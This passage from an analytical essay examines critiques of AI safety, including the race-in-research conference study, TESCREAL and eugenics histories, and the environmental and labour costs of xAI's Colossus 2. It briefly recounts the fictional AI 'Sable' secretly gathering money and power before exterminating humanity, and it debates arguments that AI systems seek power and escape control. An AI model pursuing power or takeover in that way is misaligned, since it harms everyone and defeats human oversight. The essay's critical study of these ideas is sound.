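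Wang calls safety a "boundary object", a sociological term for something that different groups can work on together without agreeing on exactly what it is. This vagueness helps people form coalitions, but it can also hide a choice they are making. Wang's example is the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Supporters can present them as a safety measure because they limit who can train powerful models. But the restrictions are mostly about competition, and Wang points out that rising tension with China may increase existential risk as much as reduce it.

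Kamala Harris, then US Vice President, took up the dispute in a speech in London on 1 November 2023, the day before she joined the British government's AI safety summit. In *Remarks by the Vice President on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), she accepted that AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons could endanger humanity's existence and said they demanded global action. She then described a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfake photographs, and asked, "is that not existential for her?" She asked the same about an older man who loses his healthcare plan because of a faulty algorithm, and about the family of a young father wrongly imprisoned because of biased facial recognition. She concluded that AI safety should cover "the full spectrum of AI risk". Wang takes her to be asking, "safety for whom?"

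Harris changes the meaning of "existential" partway through. In the debate about AI, the word refers to the survival or long-term prospects of the species, but in her question it refers to one woman's life. If it comes to cover every grave harm, people will need another word for extinction, the same problem that Trump's order caused with "superintelligence". Her conclusion doesn't depend on the broader meaning, because a government can address both kinds of danger. She also draws attention to a fact that talk of the species hides: a person who dies loses everything, whether or not anybody else dies. That is a good reason to count each victim fully, but it doesn't make one death as bad as eight billion.

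Suchman's objection also applies to Harris's list. The insurer's algorithm, the image generator and the face-matching system have different makers and need different laws, and they belong in one speech mainly because people call them all AI.

### One kind of person standing for everyone

Wang connects Harris's question to an older one in feminist philosophy, which Suchman has also discussed. Philosophers who study knowledge write sentences such as "S knows that p", where S could be anybody. Feminist critics asked who S was, because they suspected that an apparently neutral observer had a particular sort of life and missed whatever was outside it.

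The Jamaican writer and philosopher Sylvia Wynter made a more sweeping argument of this kind in a 2003 essay. In *Whose Safety?* (2026), Mírian Silva, who works with the group Black in AI Safety & Ethics, and Serena Oduro, of the research institute Data & Society, apply it to AI. As they explain it, every society defines what a human being is. Christian Europe defined people by contrast with God and the supernatural. When European thinkers turned to secular ideas, they put the rational human being at the centre and needed a new contrast. They found it in Black and Indigenous peoples, whom they described as less than human, and this helped to justify slavery and colonial conquest. Wynter calls the resulting figure "Man". He is white, Western and well off, and he is "overrepresented", meaning that people treat his interests as those of all humanity.

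Silva and Oduro think that "AI safety" works the same way, because the researchers and companies who decide what counts as safety also decide whose harm is treated as a catastrophe and whose as merely bias. They quote Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who said in 2023 that after extinction "all these other issues cease to even matter", and Geoffrey Hinton, who called replacement by digital intelligence "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination".

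Those quotations show that both men rank extinction above discrimination, but not why. Wynter's explanation is that they have a certain kind of victim in mind. A simpler one is that they are counting deaths and think extinction reasonably likely. Choosing between these explanations would require cases in which different kinds of people die in equal numbers.

Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, argues that much of what other people dread from climate change, such as forced relocation, collapsing ecosystems and the loss of a culture, has already happened to Indigenous peoples under colonialism. He adds that some of them now live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia. If Indigenous peoples have also already lived through much of what people fear from AI, it is wrong to discuss those catastrophes as though nobody had experienced anything like them.

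The destruction of one people isn't an existential risk in the standard sense, because the rest of humanity goes on. That is only a matter of definition, and doesn't make the loss any smaller. The survivors may also have knowledge that forecasters need, such as which institutions protected people in an emergency and which sacrificed them.

### Counting race in safety research

Silva and Oduro tried to test Wynter's argument with data. They collected the papers that ten leading AI conferences accepted between 2020 and 2025, excluding workshops and other side events, and found 69,290 with usable abstracts. Four of the conferences cover machine learning, three language processing, and three ethics and society. The ethics conferences are small and account for only 2.5% of the papers.

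A language model read each title and abstract and put the paper into one of four classes: ethics, safety, reliability and explanation, or everything else. Ethics meant research on harms that AI systems cause to people and groups. Safety meant work on highly capable systems, either to understand them or to prevent misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. In a second pass, a newer version of the model checked the 8,374 ethics and safety papers and removed those that raised the concern only in passing. That left 4,226 ethics papers and 2,182 safety papers. The model also recorded each paper's methods, whether the abstract mentioned harm to people, and how it dealt with race.

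Silva and Oduro wrote down beforehand what they expected and what would prove them wrong. For instance, it would have counted against them if work on race had spread through the mainstream conferences as safety research grew. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%), when they overtook ethics papers, which had stayed between 5% and 7%. But work on race did not spread in the same way, and 55% of the 254 papers that focused on it appeared at the three small ethics conferences, where safety researchers rarely publish.

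The abstracts also showed large differences in method. The table gives the shares that Silva and Oduro found.

| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Mention harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Use automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Include a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Use evidence from deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audit a system | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Only eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. Six mentioned it only as a dataset attribute, and none of the eight made it the main subject. No safety paper named Black or African-diaspora communities. Ethics researchers did a little better, naming such communities in 77 of their 4,226 papers. More than half of the papers about race referred only to "racial or ethnic minorities".

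Silva and Oduro were also surprised to find that only 28 of the safety conference papers, or 1.3%, were mainly about keeping control of AI systems, scheming and deception by AI, dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Most of the others were about working out what happens inside models, attacking models to find their weaknesses, or training them to behave. Catastrophe was rarely the topic of these papers, though fear of it may have motivated some of them.

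### How far the numbers can be trusted

The language model was given only titles and abstracts, so a paper that discussed race only in its main text was labeled as not mentioning it. Silva and Oduro checked the labels by running a different company's model on a sample. The two models agreed on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper in the first pass, and on 85% of decisions about whether an abstract mentioned harm to people. They also agreed 85% of the time on whether ethics or safety was central enough for a paper to stay in the study. But most papers passed that test, so the models would often have agreed by chance, and they scored only 0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One of the two researchers then reviewed 131 disagreements and agreed with the original label in 96 of them. Nobody checked the papers on which the models agreed, where both could have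 made the same mistake.

The definitions are a bigger problem than the labelling. The model was told to ignore catastrophic risk when it looked for harm to people, so an abstract about stopping AI from killing everyone would count as not mentioning such harm unless it also named some other harm. Ethics was defined as research on harm to people, which almost guaranteed it a high score. These rules make the gap between safety (11%) and ethics (78%) look larger than it is, but they can't explain all of it. Silva and Oduro report that 37% of the safety abstracts described no harm at all, so even if all the others had counted, the safety figure would have been 63%, still below the figure for ethics.

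The count of eight papers has a similar problem. Under the study's rules, a paper on racial bias in a chatbot normally went into the ethics class, so it could not raise the count for safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that their definitions partly produce the finding that research on race belongs to ethics. They say they don't rely on that finding, and offer three measures that are supposed to be independent of the classes. One of these, how often safety papers mention race, plainly depends on which papers are in the safety class. The other two are more convincing because they don't depend on how anyone defines safety. One is which conferences published the papers on race, and the other is how many of those papers described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety, which only three of the 254 did.

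A comparison with an earlier dataset shows how much the definition of safety matters. Roytburg and Miller, who studied which safety and ethics researchers write papers together, had classified many of the same papers using a broader definition that included making ordinary AI systems robust. Silva and Oduro matched 1,882 of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called safety, but put only 27% of them in their own safety class. They classified most of the rest as reliability or general machine learning, and about 180 as ethics. The two classifications agreed on 81% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had called ethics.

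The thirteenfold growth is in research on the most capable systems. A broader definition might give a much flatter curve and, depending on what is in those 180 papers, a higher count for race. Silva and Oduro chose the narrow definition because AI companies use something like it when they decide which dangers require them to act. They say most companies' published safety frameworks have no trigger for racial discrimination, however widespread it becomes, and name Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions. Nvidia's framework requires an ethics committee to review "unlawful discrimination at scale". The lack of such triggers elsewhere is more direct evidence of whose harm counts than the abstracts are, although a company could answer that discrimination law already applies to it and that no comparable law covers loss of control.

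Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm is called a catastrophe or bias depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is. But they did not measure severity, and an ordinary division of labour among researchers would produce much the same counts. Cancer researchers, for example, seldom write about road accidents, which doesn't mean they don't care about drivers.

Several research teams found that tools for removing toxic language, and in one case alignment training, harm people who speak African American English. The papers describe this harm as an ethics problem, but safety researchers use tools of these kinds to control how models behave. A division of labour between safety and ethics therefore doesn't excuse safety researchers from studying the side effects of their own tools. Of the 91 safety papers that evaluated how harmful or trustworthy models are, none gave race a substantial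 place, although the definition of that category included biased and unfair outputs.

### Extinction would kill every group

Tegmark's remark contains the obvious reply to all this, which is that "humanity" is the right word for the victims of one particular outcome, extinction. If AI killed everyone, it would kill Black people, Indigenous people and the woman in Harris's speech along with the well-off Western man. Most of the eight billion victims would live in Asia and Africa. Someone who works to prevent extinction is therefore trying to save mostly people who don't resemble Wynter's "Man", whatever picture of humanity that person has in mind.

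The reply works only for extinction itself. An engineered virus that killed a tenth of the world's population would kill a larger share of people in some countries than in others, because some have far more hospitals and vaccine factories. The wider definition of existential risk also includes an inescapable dystopia, whose rulers may well benefit from it. Even if AI does lead to extinction, it will have affected people very differently before then. Wang cites the political scientist Virginia Eubanks, who used the phrase "digital poorhouse" for automated systems that discriminate against people who are already disadvantaged. The hidden workers who label data for AI companies suffer other harms.

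Precautions can also harm some people more than others, but governments that treat humanity as a single victim have little reason to ask who is harmed. A filter that mistakes African American English for abuse protects some users while putting others at a disadvantage. Chip restrictions may slow a dangerous race, but they also determine which countries' researchers can work with the most powerful systems.

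Someone who takes extinction seriously can accept all of this. If a flood barrier saves a city but sends water into one district, its residents have good reason to demand a different barrier, but no reason to prefer having none. They are more likely to get a better design if they have a say before construction starts. The remedy for language filters is fairly simple, since developers can test them on African American English before release.

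## Religious, literary and eugenic histories of the AI apocalypse

Some critics ask where the idea of an AI apocalypse came from. Scholars of religion compare it with Jewish and Christian prophecies about the end of the world, and literary critics look for plots and characters from science fiction in it. Gebru and Torres trace both the ambition to build general AI and the fear of it to the eugenics movement of the twentieth century. These histories help explain why people tell the story as they do, but they don't show that it is false.

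### Apocalypse and salvation

In 2008 the religion scholar Robert Geraci published "Apocalyptic AI", an article about popular books in which the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that intelligent machines would bring a kind of paradise. Geraci argued that they had kept the outline of Jewish and Christian apocalypses, in which a flawed world gives way to a perfect one and people get new bodies to live in it, but had left out God. The anthropologist Beth Singler did fieldwork among people hoping for such a future and found despair as well as hope. The Immanent Frame, a publication on religion and public life, places AI in what the historian David Noble called "the religion of technology". It describes the Singularity, the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, as a fantasy about "a messianic robot God".

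Thelot divides the pattern into six stages. The world is in a bad state, a prophet warns of what is coming, and a time of suffering begins. Humanity's survival is in doubt until a saviour steps in, and the survivors then enter utopia. In the AI version, people start with frail bodies and limited minds. They lose their jobs as society is upended, and a misaligned superintelligence threatens to destroy them. The saviours are the few researchers who can solve the alignment problem, and the reward is abundance, perhaps with eternal life as a digital mind. Thelot also asks who would get into this heaven, since the people who imagine it are mostly Western men with access to the technology.

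Thelot builds this sequence by combining two groups' beliefs. AI enthusiasts promise an escape from the body, while the people Thelot calls doomers predict that everyone will die. In the Book of Revelation, the catastrophe clears the way for a paradise that the faithful reach, whereas the doomers predict a catastrophe that no one survives, with no paradise after it.

Thelot argues more persuasively that predictions of the end of the world have a poor track record, citing a Wikipedia list of more than 200 dates on which somebody expected it. But the list would contain only failures however large the risk was, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Most of the predictions are also religious, and their failure is weak evidence about a forecast that depends on how software behaves.

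Opponents can easily use the comparison with religion against each other. In April 2026 somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home, and police arrested a man who had written about AI causing human extinction. According to Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026), Marc Andreessen blamed an "apocalypse cult". Torres, who left evangelical Christianity and found a substitute in transhumanism, considers Andreessen a believer in the same secular religion as the people he attacked.

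### Reading doom as fiction

Lee Konstantinou teaches English at the University of Maryland and wrote the novel *Pop Apocalypse*. *Move Fast and Kill All Humans* is Konstantinou's review of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky has also written a 660,000-word Harry Potter novel, and Konstantinou reads the predictions of doom in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as more fan fiction. The book includes a short story in which an AI named Sable quietly gathers money and power before exterminating humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares say that only the ending is a prediction.

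The reading is most useful where Konstantinou examines the villain. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with almost any goal would seek power. Konstantinou thinks they modelled this AI on "a rapacious Silicon Valley billionaire" and treated wanting some power as wanting all of it. He says that wanting to cross the street gives him no reason to conquer the city, even if conquest would make crossing slightly easier. A defender can answer that a system told to make as much money as possible, unlike a person crossing a street, never finishes its task, so more power would always help. Konstantinou's objection therefore doesn't defeat the argument, but it shows that the argument depends on the kind of goal developers choose.

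Konstantinou also doubts the claim that AI will probably have goals incompatible with human life because most possible minds would. Developers don't pick a mind at random, and a system's goals depend on how they train it. Still, he thinks "discounting them would be a mistake". He is more afraid that alignment will succeed and very powerful systems will serve a handful of executives, investors and military leaders.

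In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Grba (2025) surveys the borrowings between science fiction and engineering more widely. A science fiction story starts from a "novum", an invention that readers can imagine within the story even if nobody could build it. Several generations of engineers took ideas from writers such as Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke, and novelists took ideas from the engineers. Grba worries that repetition makes some of these ideas seem established when nobody has tested them. One example is the "singularity", a word popularised by Vernor Vinge, who was both a computer scientist and a science fiction writer.

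This is better evidence about vocabulary than about arguments. Grba complains that Bostrom explains how a superintelligence might take over the world but not how it would come to exist, which is a fair complaint regardless of how fiction has portrayed robots. He is less fair when he says that software has no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose, since Bostrom treats power only as a means to other goals.

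### The seven ideologies

Gebru and Torres began using the acronym TESCREAL in 2023 and published their paper on it in the journal *First Monday* in April 2024. They wanted to know which ideologies drive the race to build AGI. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they used writings by leading figures, investigative reporting on organisations and their finances, and histories of eugenics and transhumanism.

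They describe two waves of eugenics. The first began with the Victorian scientist Francis Galton. Its supporters wanted to improve the "human stock" by encouraging some people to have children and preventing others from having them. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering seemed to make improvement possible within a single generation. Its supporters generally want individuals, not the state, to choose.

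Torres explains the seven ideologies in the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, and a Globaia guide lists the paper's evidence on each. The table combines both sources.

| Ideology | Central idea | Evidence for its place in the group |
|---|---|---|
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to improve their bodies and minds until they become "posthuman" | The biologist Julian Huxley popularised the word in 1957 and became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959 |
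| Extropianism | Intelligence, order and lifespan can grow without limit, guided by free markets | It was the first organised transhumanist movement; in 1996, leading members ranked races by intelligence on its mailing list |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will transform the world, and people should help this happen | Yudkowsky, an active Extropian in the 1990s, founded the Singularity Institute |
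| Cosmism | People will merge with machines, spread through space and remake the universe | Ben Goertzel, a former Extropian who popularised the term "artificial general intelligence", wrote its manifesto |
| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better | Yudkowsky founded its main website, LessWrong; members put great weight on IQ |
| Effective altruism | People should use evidence and calculation to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a scoring system that took points off people with IQs below 120 |
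| Longtermism | Improving the far future is a leading moral priority | It grew out of effective altruism, and Bostrom helped to found it |

Gebru and Torres give four reasons for treating these ideologies as one bundle. The ideologies share a history and many of the same people. Their followers expect either utopia or apocalypse. Discriminatory attitudes, especially about IQ, are common among them, and they have great influence in the technology industry. Torres compares the ideologies to suburbs that have spread until nobody can see the borders between them. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas drive the race to build AGI, though they don't claim that everyone who works on AGI believes them.

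Some of this evidence is much stronger than the rest. Huxley's career shows that a eugenicist promoted the word "transhumanism", but the organised movement began about thirty years later. The mailing list shows what particular members thought. One of them, Bostrom, wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. Torres reports that Bostrom later apologised for using a racial slur but did not withdraw the claim.

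Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks is the most relevant document because it helped to found the field. It lists "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will have more children and lower humanity's average intelligence, alongside nuclear war. Bostrom thought the process too slow to matter much, but the worry is still eugenic. The scoring system is more recent evidence that an organisation considered ranking people by IQ, although the test does not show that the organisation adopted the system.

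The two waves also differ morally. Governments sterilised people by force in the name of eugenics, whereas someone who takes a drug to live longer coerces nobody. Gebru and Torres doubt that this difference is fundamental, because they find that the new movement retains the old attitudes about which people are superior.

Gebru and Torres conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks and stop trying to build a machine that can do everything. Engineers can test a program that reads X-rays because they know what it is for, but nobody can design a full set of tests for a system with no particular purpose. This recommendation doesn't depend on their history of eugenics. Someone who fears extinction could also accept it, since a program that only reads X-rays is unlikely to seize control from humans. The main argument against it is that society would give up whatever a general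 system could do that a collection of narrow ones couldn't.

### The genetic fallacy

*Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some researchers in AI ethics trace all concerns about alignment to eugenics, and that some think this undermines the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of alignment research. The charge against its intellectual legitimacy risks the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim false because of where it came from. The chemist August Kekulé said that he got the idea of benzene's ring structure from a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. The daydream was not evidence either way, and chemists settled the question by studying benzene.

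Galton is a harder case for the critics. He worked out the idea of statistical correlation while studying heredity, which interested him partly because of eugenics. The mathematics is sound, so researchers are right to use correlation when they look for racial bias in software.

Thelot commits the fallacy by inferring that policymakers need not worry much about the warnings because they resemble older prophecies. Torres, one of the best-known critics of the people who warn about extinction, doesn't reason this way. They told Religion News Service that any attempt to create the TESCREAL utopia would end in human extinction, so Torres also expects extinction if the AI companies get what they want.

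### When origins do matter

Few people can check the argument for extinction themselves, so they rely on those who seem to know. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know About the Cult of AI*, Maréchal (2026) complains that the public now hears some of the movement's conclusions as settled fact, such as that AI is the most transformative technology ever and that people can only adapt to it, while its stranger beliefs go unmentioned.

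A hundred people who learned to fear AI from the same websites and seminars provide less evidence than a hundred who reached that conclusion separately. In the same way, ten flood warnings based on different river gauges are much stronger evidence than one, but nine people repeating a tenth person's warning add almost nothing to it. Sharing a source weakens people's testimony but doesn't show that they are wrong. This concern applies less to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who made their careers in mainstream AI research, although they may have picked up parts of the argument from the movement.

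The same caution applies to Torres as a witness. In *The Media Is Failing Us*, Torres (2026) describes being an active member from 2009 to 2019. That experience makes Torres well placed to report what members believed then, but gives Torres no special knowledge of what current AI systems can do.

An argument's origins also matter when it still depends on an old assumption. Many eugenicists treated intelligence as a single quantity by which they could rank people. I. J. Good's 1965 argument doesn't need that assumption, because he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Such a machine would rank above people however those activities were weighted. But someone who assumes that an AI that gets better at designing AI must also get better at persuading politicians is relying on a single scale. Researchers can test whether those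 abilities improve together, and anyone who assumes they do should cite such tests.

The definition of existential risk also contains an inherited assumption. As Grba reads Bostrom's 2002 paper, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it never reached technological maturity or never spread beyond Earth. A fair and sustainable society that stayed on Earth and stopped inventing things would then belong in the same category as a nuclear holocaust. This classification makes sense only to someone who already thinks humanity ought to transform itself and settle space. People can worry that AI might kill everybody without accepting this part of the definition.

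What counts as "extinction" depends on the future people hope for. Torres thinks that even the best outcome of the AGI race would eliminate our species, because posthumans would replace it. Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, objects in the same Religion News Service article that a digital copy with Brennan's memories and personality might still be Brennan. Konstantinou notes that Yudkowsky and Soares would eventually like someone to build a safe superintelligence but say little about this in their book. People who want to stop AI development for other reasons can still work with them, but the two men may later want to restart it.

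### Yudkowsky and Andreessen in one bundle

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan accepts part of the case for the label. A medieval peasant who heard Republicans and Democrats arguing would notice how much they agreed on, including elections and the right to criticise rulers. Yudkowsky and Andreessen similarly share the assumptions that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars.

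Brennan says Torres confuses the assumptions behind a conversation with the beliefs of everyone taking part in it. An effective altruist can worry about AI and reject transhumanism. Yudkowsky wants an indefinite halt to advanced AI research, while Andreessen wants faster development because he thinks delay causes deaths. If the same bundle of ideas leads to both positions, it can't by itself explain why anyone warns of extinction. It better explains why both men think AI is so important, which is closer to what Gebru and Torres set out to show.

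Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts. Toby Ord puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. Brennan argues that a longtermist who took that figure seriously would have to consider a temporary ban on aeroplanes. Longtermists don't campaign for one because they think AI and other threats are more likely to kill everyone. Brennan concludes that "the philosophy doesn't really enter into it". This is mostly right for large risks, but when the risk is as small as Ord's figure, the result depends on whether one counts future people.

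Yudkowsky's views on nuclear war provide evidence for both sides. He has supported military strikes on data centres to prevent superintelligence, even at the risk of a nuclear exchange, and Torres attributes this to longtermism. But Konstantinou reports that Yudkowsky puts the odds of doom at 99.5%, and someone with no interest in posthumans might accept terrible risks to avoid near-certain extinction. Brennan adds that Torres also favours a moratorium on AI research, and doubts that anyone could enforce it without some threat of force. Still, the hope of settling space was part of Yudkowsky's reasoning. When asked how many people could die to prevent AGI, he replied that there should be enough survivors to rebuild the population, because then "there's still a chance of reaching the stars someday".

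The philosopher Seth Lazar complains instead that Gebru and Torres ignore "many other strands in the history of AI". Torres grants that Microsoft and Google want profits. But companies might have raced to build general AI for the money alone, so it is still unclear how much the ideologies added.

### Warnings older than the movements

The fear of losing control of machines is older than most of the bundle. Grba notes that the mathematician John von Neumann considered the idea of runaway machine intelligence in the 1940s and rejected it. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned in an essay on the moral consequences of automation that a machine might act too fast for its operators to interfere. He argued that they should therefore be sure the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted. In 1965 Good,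 who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War, added the idea of an intelligence explosion. Huxley had popularised the word "transhumanism" by then, but the Extropians didn't organise until 1988.

Wiener's warning predates these movements, so they did not invent the worry. People who worry today did not necessarily get it from him, though, and many probably got it from Bostrom or Yudkowsky. The later writers also added a good deal that his warning doesn't require, including digital minds and the settlement of space. His warning depends on how fast a machine acts, how well its operators have specified its purpose, and whether they can stop it in time.

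## What the analysis gains from counting land, energy and labour

Someone has to build and power a dangerous machine before anyone has to stop it. The political economy of AI is the study of who owns the technology, pays for it, works on it and profits from it. Scholars who take this approach start from places an inspector could visit, such as mines, power plants and data-labelling offices.

### From a smart speaker to an empire

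Kate Crawford, a professor at the University of Southern California, made the approach widely known with her 2021 book *Atlas of AI*. She told MIT Technology Review (2021) that she wanted to understand how AI is made "in the broadest sense", which meant looking at natural resources, energy, hidden labour along the supply chain, and the data that companies extract from everyday devices.

In a project called "Anatomy of AI", Crawford had already traced the resources, labour and data that a single Amazon Echo, a voice-controlled speaker, draws on during its lifetime. According to the Computer History Museum's *Mining More Than Data*, the device ends up in an electronic waste dump in a place like Ghana or Pakistan. Customers see only a clean new object that answers questions. Crawford concludes that AI is an extractive industry.

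She also says that AI is neither artificial nor intelligent. In passages quoted by Chen in *Kate Crawford (2021) — In Atlas of AI*, she calls it "a registry of power", because building it at scale takes so much capital that the systems end up serving "existing dominant interests". The supply chain supports her claim that AI isn't artificial, since it shows how much rock, fuel and human effort go into the product. But it isn't evidence about whether AI is intelligent. A chess grandmaster also depends on farmers, teachers and somebody's money, and nobody judges the grandmaster's play by listing them. Evangelical Focus' *‘Atlas of AI’ by Kate Crawford* (2023) quotes her remark that AI systems can't discern anything without extensive training, but this doesn't tell us what they can do after training.

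The journalist Karen Hao took the approach further in *Empire of AI* (2025), a book about OpenAI and its industry. C-VILLE Weekly's *Karen Hao’s new book explores the impact of artificial intelligence* reports that she drew on more than 300 interviews with about 260 people, including data workers in Venezuela, Uruguay and Kenya. Hao compares AI companies to colonial empires because, as Analyse Asia's *The AI Industry Is Building Modern Empires with Karen Hao* summarises her argument, they take data that belongs to other people, exploit the workers who annotate it and monopolise knowledge. The comparison is loose, because empires ruled by force, whereas people who live near a data centre can still vote and sue. It is more useful for drawing attention to where the companies' wealth comes from and how little of it reaches the people who do the work.

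Hao told The Intercept (2026) that companies have used the narrative of artificial general intelligence to acquire "capital, land, energy, water, data", and that the infrastructure they are building is "not technically necessary". Whether it is necessary depends on what it is for. The narrow systems that Gebru and Torres recommend don't need a data centre with its own power plant, but a company trying to outdo its rivals at everything probably does. Hao's real disagreement with the companies is therefore about what they are trying to build.

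### What 946 megawatts means

Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee, belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI, which is now part of SpaceX under the name SpaceXAI. It is the second-largest AI data centre in the world by power in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), behind Anthropic and Amazon's site at New Carlisle. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that the computing hardware at Colossus 2 can draw 946 megawatts. If it did so for every hour of a year, it would use

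946 megawatts × 8,760 hours = 8.29 million megawatt-hours,

which is 8.29 terawatt-hours, or 8.29 billion kilowatt-hours. The average American household bought 863 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024, or 10,356 over the year, according to the EIA's *2024 Average Monthly Bill* (the EIA is the federal government's energy statistics agency). So the equivalent number of homes is

8.29 billion ÷ 10,356 ≈ 800,000.

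Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, which would put the number of homes between roughly 570,000 and 1.1 million. The 946 megawatts are a capacity, so a company that leaves some of its chips idle will use less, but the figure excludes the electricity that the cooling system uses.

Americans used 4,195 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to an EIA figure reported in the Arizona Daily Star. Colossus 2 would add about 0.2% to that total. The same electricity sounds enormous when described as enough for "as much as 800,000 homes" and trivial when described as "0.2%". A writer who gives only one of these figures is choosing a frame, and neither figure shows where the electricity comes from.

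### Who supplies the power, and who lives beside it

Most of the electricity for xAI's Colossus 2 data center comes from gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026) reports that the company brought in portable turbines because the local grid couldn't deliver enough electricity on its timetable. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that xAI may have picked Mississippi to get faster approval.

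Money is enough to explain the hurry, even if nobody involved believes a superintelligence is coming. Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that an AI data centre can earn $10 million to $12 million a year for each megawatt. At 946 megawatts, that is $9.5 billion to $11.4 billion a year, so each month of waiting for the grid could cost the owner about $800 million or more.

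In January 2026 xAI said it was running 27 turbines without permits. By July the number was 59, according to Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026), whose reporters had seen messages between regulators and company representatives. Gaffney reports that Mississippi's regulators counted 69 that month, with a combined capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, which rivals that of the largest power plants in the state.

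Earthjustice, one of two legal groups representing the opponents in court, reports in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the nearest homes are half a mile from the site and an elementary school is a mile away. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* that about 94% of the people living within five miles on the Tennessee side are Black. That doesn't prove that anyone chose the site because of race, since companies also look for cheap land and existing power lines. But the site's location answers Wang's question, "safety for whom?", by showing who lives near it.

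Taylor Logsdon, who lives in the Southaven neighbourhood of Colonial Hills, told Gaffney that the noise keeps her children awake. Her husband earns $21 an hour as a landscaper and their mortgage is about $500 a month, and she doesn't think they could afford to move.

The exhaust contains carbon dioxide, which warms the whole planet wherever it is emitted, and nitrogen oxides, which mostly harm people nearby. According to the Nashville radio station WPLN, the Southern Environmental Law Center, the other legal group in the case, estimated that 59 turbines would emit the equivalent of 7 to 8 million tons of carbon dioxide a year. Cumberland, Tennessee's largest coal plant, is the only power plant in the region that emits more, with 9.4 million tons in 2023. The company's own data imply nitrogen oxide emissions of about 4,400 tons a year, more than Cumberland's 3,921. The carbon comparison is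 somewhat unfair to xAI because it assumes that the turbines never stop, while Cumberland's figure is its actual emissions.

Estimates of the damage to health are more contested. The Southern Environmental Law Center's *New study finds proposed xAI gas plant could worsen regional air pollution* (2026) reports a Harvard-trained scientist's estimate of $30 million to $44 million a year for the 41 permanent turbines xAI wanted to install. American agencies have usually valued one prevented death at more than $10 million, so this amounts to a few deaths a year, or the equivalent in illness. The Center commissioned the study and is fighting the plant, which is a reason to check the study's assumptions. The Memphis Flyer reports that a state regulator told a public hearing the plant could meet all federal and state air standards. Both the estimate and the regulator could be right, since fine particles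 do some harm even at levels the law allows.

The Daily Memphian's *Professor says xAI turbines don't affect air quality* reports that modelling by Chunrong Jia of the University of Memphis found the turbines would not threaten local air quality if the company's claims about them were accurate. But Jia described the facility as being in the middle of a large area of vacant land, when it is half a mile from people's houses. His result also depends on figures from xAI, which publicly acknowledged fewer than half of the turbines Reuters later found.

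### Who pays, and who owns the output

Data centres that buy electricity from the grid can push up their neighbours' bills, because utilities may have to build new plants and lines. It is hard to say by how much. Facilities Dive (2026) reports that the EIA expects household prices in parts of the East Coast to rise by as much as 7% a year for two years, but utilities there blame fuel prices and storm-proofing as well as growing demand. xAI avoided some of this problem in Southaven by building its own power plant, but this left residents living near the turbines.

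Memphis collects taxes from xAI. In NCRC's *South Memphis Residents Skeptical of Musk’s xAI Economic Growth Claims*, State Representative Justin Pearson said this money is less than about 1% of the city's budget and "is not worth our lives".

SpaceXAI owns the chips at Colossus 2 and trains its chatbot Grok there. Epoch AI lists Anthropic and the coding company Cursor as other users. Anthropic also rents the older Colossus 1 nearby for $1.25 billion a month, according to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). The Pentagon has a contract worth up to $200 million for xAI's products.

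During the public argument over Coxon's resignation, the company he had left was a tenant in Memphis, but a reader could follow the whole debate without learning this. The tenancy matters to anyone who wants to know how the industry treats people now, though it has no bearing on whether Coxon was right.

### Ghost work

Some of the labour in AI is as easy to overlook as the power plant. Ghost work is paid human work that customers mistake for the output of software. The anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri popularised the term in a 2019 book. Ghost workers label training data, evaluate what a model produces and take over when a task is too hard for the machine. Bender (2026) points out in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* that the platforms that hire them out identify them to clients only by number, which makes them seem interchangeable. Companies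 are more open about prestigious workers. OpenAI, for example, advertised the 260 physicians who had annotated 600,000 outputs for its health product.

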